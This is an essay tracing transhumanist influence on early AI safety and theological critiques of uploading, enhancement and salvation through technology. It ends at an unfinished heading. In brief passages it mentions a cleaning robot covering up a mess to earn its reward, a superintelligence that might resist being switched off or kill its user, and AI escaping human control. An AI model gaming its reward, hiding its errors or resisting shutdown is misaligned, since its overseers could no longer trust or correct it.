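# Theological critiques of transhumanism, mind uploading and human enhancement in the origins of AI safety

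## What do transhumanists want, and what do theologians mean by a human person?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and present levels of intelligence. Many of the people who first argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity were transhumanists. Some of them also proposed transhumanist technologies as ways to survive advanced AI: copying minds into computers, joining brains to machines, or raising human intelligence enough for people to control the AI they were building. Religious thinkers have long objected to these technologies, but their objections have mostly concerned medicine, ageing or immortality, and seldom AI risk. Transhumanists and religious thinkers also mean different things by many of the words they share, including "human" and "immortality".

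### The transhumanist vocabulary

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a two-part definition of transhumanism that supporters and critics still quote. It is a movement which holds that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by using technology to end ageing and greatly increase intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. It is also the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technology. Bostrom includes human extinction among the dangers.

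Critics tend to use only the first part of Bostrom's definition. In *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation for Christianity and science, Paul Sheehan quotes both parts but bases his working definition only on the first. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a Vatican document of 2026, likewise defines transhumanism by its wish to overcome ageing and death, and adds that the movement is naively uncritical of progress. The second part of Bostrom's definition counts against that judgement.

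Max More's older definition, written in 1990 and repeated in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, has a different emphasis. In it, the aim is to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. On a strict reading, the beneficiary is intelligence, whoever or whatever has it.

"Posthuman" causes more confusion. For Bostrom, a posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present people that it is no longer clearly human. It might be an augmented person, an enhanced copy of a mind or a wholly artificial intelligence. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, in Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022), lists some of Bostrom's markers of a posthuman condition, including a life expectancy above 500 years. The Vatican uses "posthumanism" to mean the view that there is no human form worth preserving and that the line between humans and machines should dissolve,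 which a person who hopes to become posthuman can still reject.

Singularitarianism is the belief that smarter-than-human intelligence will soon transform the world and that people should work to make this go well. The "singularity" is the conjectured moment of transformation. In the usual account, a system somewhat more intelligent than its designers builds a better system faster than they could have. The new system does the same, and within months, days or even hours the world has changed almost beyond recognition. Bostrom reports that transhumanists differ widely over how likely this is, so a transhumanist need not be a singularitarian.

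AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. The gravest danger it addresses is existential risk, Bostrom's term for a threat of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Neither definition requires anyone to want a longer life or a faster brain.

Four transhumanist proposals matter most to the dispute.

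Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In one version Bostrom describes, technicians would cut a brain into thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope and use software to reconstruct the connections among the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. They would also need the strength of each connection and a model of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. The copy would then run with a simulated or robotic body.

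Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live far beyond the present maximum. Transhumanists look to measures such as repeatedly replacing worn-out tissue with new tissue grown from stem cells, because curing diseases one at a time would not extend life that far.

Merging with machines means linking brains to computers so closely that the two work together. An implant that reads activity in one part of the brain and writes signals into another is an early, modest case. Cognitive enhancement means raising memory, attention or reasoning beyond the normal range, for example with a drug that improves a healthy student's recall. The proposals overlap, since an implant could also improve the student's recall.

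### Where therapy ends

Enhancement is defined by contrast with therapy, which restores health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) describes the standard usage, in which an enhancement is a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Whether a technology is an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

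The distinction between therapy and enhancement then depends on where health ends, and the obvious standard is normal functioning for a person's age and sex. By that standard, a vaccine should count as an enhancement, because it raises a healthy child's resistance above its natural level, yet hardly anyone thinks vaccination falls outside medicine. Another approach asks whether there is a disease to treat. Growth hormone is therapy for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a short child with normal levels. This test fits vaccines slightly better, because they target a disease, but the child who receives one doesn't have that disease. Writers on disability also object that the normal range seems to imply that a powered wheelchair should stop at the distance where a person walking would tire.

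Spectacles are hard to classify as therapy or enhancement for a different reason. They bring a short-sighted person up to ordinary vision, which looks like therapy, but the encyclopedia lists them with music lessons and fitness routines as everyday ways of enhancing human capacities. A strict reading of the standard definition excludes them, because they change nothing in the body. Laser surgery does change the body, and surgery meant to correct poor sight may leave the patient seeing better than most people do, which makes it both therapy and enhancement.

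The memory implant is the hard case because it comes closest to what transhumanists have in mind. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices for the hippocampus, a brain region people need to form new memories. The device records the firing of cells in one part of the hippocampus. A mathematical model fitted to the patient converts the recording into the pattern that a neighbouring part should produce, and electrodes deliver that pattern as small pulses. In the first human trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury improved by about 35 per cent on a test that asked them to pick out an image they had seen shortly before.

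Eight patients is a very small sample, and later results are mixed. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* reports tests of fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one.

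Mo and colleagues limit their review to therapy and exclude cognitive enhancement because there is no ethical consensus about it. Nothing in how the device works enforces this limit, which depends on how doctors use it. Using the same electrodes to help a healthy person would be enhancement. A patient whose memory ended up better than it was before the accident would have received both therapy and enhancement.

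The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mixed cases like these do not abolish the distinction. People can still tell many uses apart and judge them differently. But a religious objection to enhancement has to be about a use or a purpose, because a hospital may be using the same machine to treat patients.

### What theologians mean by a person

Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, calls human nature "a half-baked beginning that we can learn to remold". Theologians usually start from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image and likeness. Many believers derive human dignity from this teaching, known as the image of God (*imago Dei*). Peter Søes, in *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, counts only three explicit mentions of it in the Old Testament and finds no consensus on its meaning among the theologians who have built on them. Three readings recur,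 and each gives enhancement a different significance.

On the oldest view, the image of God is a capacity. An overview from the Lausanne Movement, an evangelical network, gives reason and self-consciousness as examples. If this view is right, strengthening human reason might seem to improve the image, and a machine that reasons might seem to possess it. A patient with severe brain damage might seem to have lost part of it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that all people have equal dignity.

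The relational reading avoids that result because it locates the image of God in people's relationships with God and one another, and no implant could add to that image. Richard Middleton (2016), in *Image of God*, traces this reading mainly to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth (1886–1968), who understood both God and humanity in terms of relationship.

For some decades, Old Testament scholars have leaned towards a third reading, in which the image is a task. Ancient Near Eastern kings ruled as the living images of their gods, and the Hebrew word for "image" can also mean a statue. On this reading of Genesis, every human being has the royal task of representing God in the care of creation. Søes thinks the task follows from the image but does not constitute it. In his view, people share in an image that God already has, which the apostle Paul identifies with Christ. The task reading leaves the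 most room for technology. In the ISCAST paper, Sheehan appeals to the similar idea that humans are stewards of creation when he argues that enhancement is not necessarily opposed to Christianity.

A second teaching, in which Catholic doctrine follows Aristotle, is that the soul is the "form" of the body. This means the soul is whatever organises matter into one living human being, rather than a separate thing the body carries, as in ordinary speech. The International Theological Commission concludes that the body is essential to who a person is, although it also holds that the soul is immortal. Transhumanists more often locate the person in a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which could in principle run on other hardware.

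This is why Christians put weight on the resurrection of the body, the belief that God will raise the dead to transformed bodily life. Resurrection differs both from the survival of a soul or mind alone and from never dying. The Catholic theologian Terence Nichols, whom Peters quotes in his Patheos essay, argues that in the New Testament eternal life comes only through and after death, so postponing death, for however long, is not eternal life.

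In Christian teaching, grace is God's free gift, which brings people to a fulfilment they cannot reach by their own powers. Its final effect is theosis, or divinisation, in which people come to share in God's own life. The idea is central to Eastern Orthodoxy, but Catholics hold it too. In the *Paradiso*, Dante called it *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human, more than six centuries before the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism". The Commission therefore does not object to the wish to surpass oneself, which it considers part of human nature, but is concerned with whether people receive this transcendence from God or produce it themselves.

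Eschatology, the teaching about the final destiny of persons and the world, extends the same contrast to history. Peters places progress in *futurum*, the future that people build out of what already exists, and resurrection in *adventus*, the future that only God can bring about.

### Two old errors

Critics often say that transhumanists repeat Gnosticism or Pelagianism, two teachings that the early Church rejected. *Placuit Deo* (2018), a letter to Catholic bishops from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, describes both.

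The Gnostics of the first and second centuries generally believed that each of them carried a divine spark inside a body foreign to their true selves. They thought secret knowledge revealed the spark and set it free. They therefore saw the body as something like a prison and salvation as an escape from it. Christians answered that God made the material world good and will save the body along with the soul.

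Pelagianism arose around the monk Pelagius in the fifth century. Pelagians denied that human freedom was so damaged that God had to heal it from within before anyone could do good. They still accepted grace as outside help, such as a light or a good example, so the usual summary, that people can perfect themselves by their own effort, is too simple.

*Placuit Deo* is about modern individualism and private spirituality, and it never mentions transhumanism. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith warns that its comparison covers only general features, since the ancient world and modern secular society differ greatly. The International Theological Commission went further in 2026 and found features of a new Gnosticism in transhumanist and posthumanist thought.

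The charge of Gnosticism concerns the body, so it applies most naturally to uploading. Bostrom replies that an upload could have a simulated body with all the usual sensations. The charge of Pelagianism concerns who does the saving, so a critic could bring it even against life extension, which tries to keep the body alive.

### Three kinds of objection

People who object to transhumanism may be claiming that the technology will not work, that using it would be wrong, or that the hope placed in it is misdirected. They often make these claims together, though each needs its own evidence.

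Whether an upload or a 500-year life is possible is a question for science and, where minds are concerned, for philosophy. Critics who say it would be wrong usually assume that it is possible. The International Theological Commission, for instance, fears a division between an enhanced, perhaps immortal class and a humanity left behind as primitive, which could happen only if the enhancements worked. Critics who say the hope placed in the technology is misdirected can accept that it works and that using it is permissible, but they deny that it can give people what they are ultimately looking for.

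These claims are easy to mix, as in a passage by the philosophical theologian Benedikt Göcke that Peters quotes at length. Göcke first questions feasibility, observing that even an ageless body could die by violence and that the universe will eventually be unable to support life. He then argues that what matters to God is the moral quality of a life and its response to his call, so its length is "eschatologically irrelevant". This is the charge of misdirected hope, which would stand even if physics allowed people to live for ever.

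Göcke's argument is also no reason to ban anything. Peters accepts its conclusion and still thanks transhumanists for whatever they do to improve life in this world. Both men are writing about immortality, and neither applies the argument to AI safety. In that field, it would be relevant to someone who expects merging with machines to bring humanity its final fulfilment, but would have little relevance to someone who wants an implant only to stay alive.

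## How much of AI safety came out of transhumanism?

The first organisation devoted to the dangers of superintelligent AI came out of transhumanist circles, and its founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. The worry that machines might escape human control is older than the organised transhumanist movement, and mathematicians and engineers developed it without arguing that people should become posthuman. Transhumanist influence still matters because Bostrom included some of the movement's aims in the definition of existential risk, and people who now use the term can easily miss them.

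### From Huxley to the mailing lists

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) credits Julian Huxley with first using the word "transhumanism", in a 1957 book. Huxley wanted a name for the belief that the whole human species could transcend itself, not just a few exceptional individuals. He described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More's 1990 definition goes further, with intelligent life moving beyond the human form altogether.

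A movement took shape only at the end of the 1980s. More and a collaborator, Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Their principles included "boundless expansion" and, at first, a libertarian faith in "spontaneous order". The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list probably mattered more. People on the list argued about nanotechnology, uploading, AI and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), often well ahead of anything in print. The participants included the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

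The list already had a text about the danger of AI, a 1993 essay in which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought this might mean physical extinction. In 1998 Hanson gathered comments on the essay and opened a discussion of it on the list. Yudkowsky thought More's comments underestimated how unlike a human mind an AI would be, and he began drafting a design of his own.

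Transhumanists disagreed about whether the danger was a reason to hold back. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but that a culture hoping to survive had little choice but to build them. So transhumanist beliefs did not by themselves make people cautious about AI, though they did allow people to discuss superintelligence seriously when few academics would.

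Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to win the academic respect that the Extropians lacked. The association was open to people of any political view and had about 3,000 members by 2005, the year Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

### An institute for hastening the Singularity

On 1 January 2000, in a post headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010. In *The Plan to Singularity* itself he wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first email on a new mailing list, SL4, to 6 February and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July. SL4 stands for "shock level 4",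 the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling a future a person can contemplate calmly.

By its own account, the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded by Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the original mission as building *safe* advanced AI. The two descriptions are compatible because the founders wanted speed and also expected to have to design the machine's goals. When the institute became a registered charity, its announcement, carried in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed work on both "seed AI" (AI that can redesign itself) and "Friendly AI" (AI with benevolent goals).

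Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in autobiographical essays in 2008. In the late 1990s he had assumed that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence would discover it sooner than people could and would act on it, so delaying its creation would only prolong suffering. His doubts began with his work on Friendly AI, which he first treated as a fallback in case there was no objective morality for the machine to find and someone had to give it goals. During that work he came to think his original assumption was wrong even if objective morality existed, because knowing what is right motivates only a mind that is already built to care about it. A powerful system would pursue whatever goals it had, and most possible goals leave no room for people.

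Bostrom later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. As Burden and colleagues explain it, intelligence here means skill at prediction and planning, and any level of it can go with any goal. The argument uses no specifically transhumanist ideas and, if anything, removed a reason for transhumanist optimism.

Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's focus on risk to 2005, while Burden and colleagues say the date is unclear. MIRI now calls for AI development to stop altogether until researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and it now supports making people more intelligent as one way to solve it.

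The vocabulary changed as well. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to forget the word "Singularity", because it has picked up "unsavory connotations", and think of an "intelligence explosion" instead. Mollie Gleiberman, a critic of the movement, sees the substitution as an attempt to get away from fringe rhetoric. Both could be right, since a writer may drop a word both because it misleads readers and because it embarrasses him.

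### What Bostrom counted as a catastrophe

While Yudkowsky was revising his plans, Bostrom gave the field its central concept, existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as a risk whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four classes and named them after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he replaced them with four new classes that roughly correspond to the old ones.

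| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| **Bang:** intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| **Crunch:** human life continues but never develops into posthumanity | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| **Shriek:** some form of posthumanity arises, but a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
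| **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value | **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

The transhumanist aim is plainest in the crunch, which Bostrom says happens when "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted". Posthumanity here means a whole society of posthumans. Nobody has to die early or suffer for a crunch to occur. Under the 2002 definition, an existential disaster has happened even in a peaceful and prosperous world if people there live about eighty years and their descendants always will.

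Bostrom's own examples are mostly grimmer. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world and stays in power through surveillance or mind control. But in another, "technological arrest", humanity never reaches posthumanity simply because the step proves too difficult.

Bostrom even considered whether delay alone could be a catastrophe. If a desirable future has to include the people alive today, then reaching posthumanity smoothly but eighty years late would count as a shriek, because almost all of them would have died first. He noted that this depends on a deep question about value, which he left open.

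None of this shows that crunches drove the early work on AI risk. Bostrom thought them much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. One of the bangs he listed was a badly programmed superintelligence that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. Someone can fear that outcome without wanting to become posthuman. Yet in the same paper he argued for developing superintelligence early, because it would help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually.

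In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorted humanity's prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. The 2013 revision replaced posthumanity in the class definitions with "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

The change of label also changed how some futures were classified. In Bostrom's account, a mature civilisation must be able to enhance human biology and run emulated brains soon after choosing to, but it need not do either. A society that mastered these technologies and declined to use them on people would have been a crunch in 2002, at least if it declined for ever. In the later scheme it would not count as stagnation, although someone might still argue that it had wasted its potential and call it a flawed realisation.

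The older aim persisted. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that permanently preventing any such transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He also defined "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, whether or not it belongs to our species. Read strictly, this definition means machines could replace every human being without "human extinction" in his sense, and whether the result was a catastrophe would depend on what the machines were like. He gives machines without consciousness as an example of flawed realisation. Believers who see the image of God in human beings have reason to object to Bostrom's definition of humanity, even if they want to prevent the same AI disaster.

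Transhumanist assumptions also affect how much Bostrom thinks is at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length are possible. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, they could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. Running minds on computers raises the figure to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, 10²⁰ times as many. Someone who denies that an uploaded mind would be a person would exclude nearly all of those years.

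The practical conclusion still holds, though, on the smallest of the three figures, which assumes neither space travel nor uploading. Even then, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. That calculation assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones and that their value simply adds up, which many philosophers dispute. Bostrom also offers other reasons, including the theological one that a God who made the world and the human species might be displeased if people destroyed his masterpiece.

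### The other line of descent

Several people had raised the problem of controlling machines before the Extropy Institute was founded. EA Crux Project's *History of AI Safety* names the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good among the field's early figures. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. He returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book about cybernetics and religion.

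I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument that the Singularitarians later took up. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom quoted the passage in his history of transhumanism but stopped just before that condition. By 1970 Good wanted an association to work out the safeguards.

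The two lines meet early, since Vinge built on Good, and Yudkowsky credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion". But this exchange of ideas did not produce an organisation. In early 2012, the only major research institutes focused largely on existential risk were Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close connections with transhumanism.

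Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, began advancing rapidly in 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience in 2014. Burden and colleagues date a new era in AI safety from about then, with more money and far more experimental work. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and recast Wiener's warning as an engineering problem. He argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

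In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess to earn its reward. The paper's arguments do not depend on mind uploading being possible.

The astronomer Martin Rees was sceptical of the Singularity but took the dangers of technology very seriously, warning in *Our Final Century* that civilisation might not survive the twenty-first century. Burden and colleagues note that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, in which some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

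The early transhumanist influence may have survived as the field broadened. EA Crux Project lists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson as a major figure of the founding period. People from the early circles took their ideas into the laboratories, where they worked with engineers who had never heard of the Extropians.

### The TESCREAL thesis

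*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the best-known attempt to join all this into a single tradition. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through the universe. Rationalism here means the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time, and longtermists give priority to the very long-term future.

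Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, funders and a vision of utopia, and that together they explain why so many companies treat building artificial general intelligence as a goal that needs no defence. They trace that vision to twentieth-century eugenics. They also object on engineering grounds, independent of the history, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything.

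Gleiberman (2023) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Effective Altruism*, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her evidence of continuity between the two movements is strong. She quotes the Singularity Institute asking donors in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?", which sounds much like later effective altruism. She also cites a strategy paper from the same year in which James Hughes, secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, urged transhumanists to support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed, partly because this would win them allies.

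Her evidence about motive is weaker. Hughes's paper shows that one organiser saw a tactical advantage in talking about safety, but it can't show that Yudkowsky or Bostrom was insincere about AI. MIRI's call for a halt fits poorly with a theory in which warnings serve to promote the technology. Gleiberman can reply that Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote in 2018 that never building such an AI would be a tragedy comparable to being killed by one. MIRI's proposed halt would also last only until the alignment problem is solved, whereas someone who objected to superintelligence as such would want a permanent one.

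Transhumanism's several links with eugenics vary in strength. Huxley, whom Bostrom credits with naming transhumanism, was an active eugenicist and president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for and repudiated a 1990s email to the Extropians' list in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people.

In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom discussed "dysgenic" pressures. He suggested that if intellectually gifted people went on having fewer children, humanity might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species, an outcome he classed as a "crunch". He largely dismissed the danger because measured IQ had been rising, evolution was too slow to matter, and genetic engineering would soon overtake it. Three years later he described how the same fear for "the quality of the human gene pool"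 had led governments to adopt eugenics programmes, under which American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. A note to the 2013 paper still lists irreversible decline of the gene pool as one reason why a collapsed civilisation might never recover.

These passages show that an old eugenic worry had a small place in the founding texts on existential risk. They don't show that Bostrom favoured coercion. In his history, he condemns the state eugenics programmes and describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement safely available to everyone who wants it. Gebru and Torres reply that eugenics can work through parents' choices as well as through the state, because those choices still rank some kinds of people above others. Eugenic ideas have no bearing on some parts of the case for AI safety, such as whether a capable machine might resist being switched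 off.

Defenders answer that the acronym groups together people who oppose one another. Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who also falls under the label, wants it to go faster and regards the safety movement as an obstacle. Ben Goertzel, a prominent transhumanist and AI researcher, thinks the existential risk is low. Critics reply that these people still share the expectation that superintelligence will decide humanity's future. That is fair as history, since people with common intellectual origins can disagree about everything else, but the label can explain only so much if it doesn't indicate whether someone wants the technology built.

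No published survey appears to have asked current AI safety researchers whether they are transhumanists, or whether they would regard a future of permanently unenhanced human beings as a catastrophe. Defenders of the field often say that most of its members no longer hold such views, which is plausible given how many engineers have joined since 2014. For now, both that claim and the critics' belief that transhumanist aims still guide the field are impressions.

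## Is transhumanism a rival account of salvation?

Rees dismissed belief in the Singularity by comparing it to belief in the Rapture. Many theologians take the comparison more seriously and argue that transhumanists offer a complete account of salvation that competes with the Christian one. This charge is fair against transhumanists who expect technology to give people everything they ultimately hope for, but much weaker against those who want a cure for ageing and leave questions of ultimate meaning alone. The resemblance to religion also doesn't show whether any particular transhumanist prediction is true.

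### The objection step by step

An account of salvation describes what is wrong with human life, what could rescue people from it, and what they will be like afterwards. As theological critics read transhumanism, the evil is finitude, or having limits, the most obvious of which is death. The remedy is technology, and the final state is a deathless life with much greater powers. Christians also hope for victory over death and a transformed life, but they expect both from God. The critics therefore see transhumanism and Christianity as offering rival ways to fulfil the same hope, and conclude that anyone who looks to technology for what only God can give will be disappointed.

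The weak step in the argument is the claim that transhumanism competes with religious accounts of salvation. Doctors also treat death as an evil and use technology against it, but people don't regard medicine as a rival religion. Two accounts of salvation compete only if both are meant to meet the same need and each is presented as sufficient. *Saved through technology*, a survey of theological responses to transhumanism, finds that much depends on how a writer understands "salvation". An effective treatment for ageing would provide at least some of it if the word means escape from death, but no treatment is meant to provide it if the word means reconciliation with God.

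Christians don't usually regard finitude as an evil in itself, since they believe God made creatures with limits and called them good. They think people most need saving from sin, which estranges them from God and from one another. To show that transhumanism is a rival account of salvation, then, a critic has to find transhumanists who think finitude is the deepest thing wrong with human beings and that technology is the whole answer. Some transhumanists do think this. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 9*, Peters quotes the slogan "Religion promises but science delivers" and reports that transhumanists commonly expect science to replace religion in the search for something like salvation.

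### Two Vatican documents

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, the International Theological Commission begins with finitude. Human beings are the only creatures on earth who know they are finite, and the Commission describes four ways of responding. People can treat the finite as absolute, escape into a "fictitious infinity", try to come to terms with their limits, or, as Christians are to do, live in the tension between the finite and the infinite while hoping for a fulfilment they receive as a gift. The Commission considers transhumanism a naive and arrogant presumption because its supporters look for immortality within this world. It considers posthumanism a form of escapism because posthumanism starts by devaluing the human.

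The Commission then questions the motive behind both movements, finding in them a negative judgement on the human condition itself. It asks whether "resentment" towards real life is a good starting point for progress, though it exempts the struggle against unjust conditions from this criticism. But motives are hard to establish from outside, and a person can want to cure ageing out of love for the people it kills. The Commission also attributes to both movements the slogan that everything technology can do to improve the human condition must be done. That fits Moravec better than Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped.

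The Commission argues that humanity needs a saving relationship with God, not "an evolutionary leap". In its account, salvation in Christ surpasses the human only by taking it up, purifying it and recreating it. The Commission contrasts this gift with the dream of "becoming like gods", the serpent's promise in Genesis, and quotes Pope Francis, who wrote that people become fully human when they let God make them more than human. The argument concerns identity as well as grace, because replacing human beings with something better would not save them.

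Unusually for a theological text on transhumanism, the document discusses artificial general intelligence, which the Commission describes as a future technology able to take over all the computational and operational work of human intelligence. The Commission warns that the consequences of this technology could escape human control where people have deliberately weakened or abandoned parts of their own intelligence. Some expect that people would then ask AI to manage the problems AI had created, and that this could become irreversible. The technical account is shaky, since the Commission ties such systems to future quantum processors, which today's leading AI models don't use. The Commission also calls artificial general intelligence far off, then says in the next sentence that it may be imminent. Still, the theologians both reject transhumanism and fear a loss of control over AI, and see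 no conflict between the two positions.

The Commission is an advisory body, and its members approved the text unanimously in 2025. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, authorised its publication on 9 February 2026 after Pope Leo XIV had given his approval. Permission to publish does not make the theologians' arguments papal teaching, and Catholics may disagree with them.

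An encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, has much more authority. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about AI and human dignity. He dated it 15 May, the anniversary of Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour, and presented it on 25 May. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* contrasts the encyclical with *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier document on AI from two Vatican departments, and describes the encyclical as carrying the full weight of Catholic social teaching. Catholics owe such teaching serious assent, but an encyclical is not infallible simply because a pope wrote it.

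Leo discusses transhumanism in the encyclical's chapter on AI, after sections on the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating the whole world as material to control, and on the governance of AI. He calls transhumanism and posthumanism "underlying narratives", so he treats them as part of the background to AI, whereas most earlier theologians treated them as a topic in medical ethics. He defends human limits, then describes the authentic "more than human" as the work of grace. According to the summary in The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, he argues that people fully realise their potential in Christ and his Church. He also invokes Augustine's two cities, one built by love of self and the other by love of God.

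National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) observes that Leo emphasizes humanism more than revelation. It suggests he does so because he thinks a technological culture has so eroded people's understanding of the human person that some philosophical repair has to come first. If so, people who don't share his faith should be able to accept much of his case, though they have no reason to accept his claim that grace is the only way to become more than human.

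### Protestant versions

Protestants make much the same objection, usually with more attention to the resurrection. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted a technological "resurrection" in which computers preserve people's minds until better bodies are ready. An article from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, likens this to the belief of many Christians that the soul leaves the dying body, waits without one, and receives a glorified body at the resurrection. The article argues that transhumanists are right to long for transcendence and wrong only about the means.

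The parallel depends on uploading, however, because someone who hopes to live to 500 by replacing worn-out tissue expects no death, waiting period or new body. The Gospel Coalition also appeals to history, citing the Tower of Babel and Judah's reliance on Egypt's army as cases where human achievement failed those who trusted it. Such stories are a warning against pride, but they are poor evidence about whether a given technology will work, since other human efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, have succeeded.

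In his 2011 essay *Whose Salvation? Which Eschatology?*, the Protestant ethicist Brent Waters described Christianity and transhumanism as competing religions of salvation. He thought they agreed on much, including that death is an enemy, but disagreed about who defeats it. An article from the evangelical Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood (CBMW, 2025) similarly contrasts Christian reliance on faith and grace with transhumanist reliance on science and innovation.

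In *Homo Novus*, the theologian Oliver Dürr describes the transhumanist hope as one of self-redemption and adds that the better future may belong to humanity's artificial successors rather than to humanity. This objection is sharper than a general complaint about pride because it concerns who would be saved. It applies directly to Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity", which machines alone could satisfy.

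### Does the likeness show that the belief is false?

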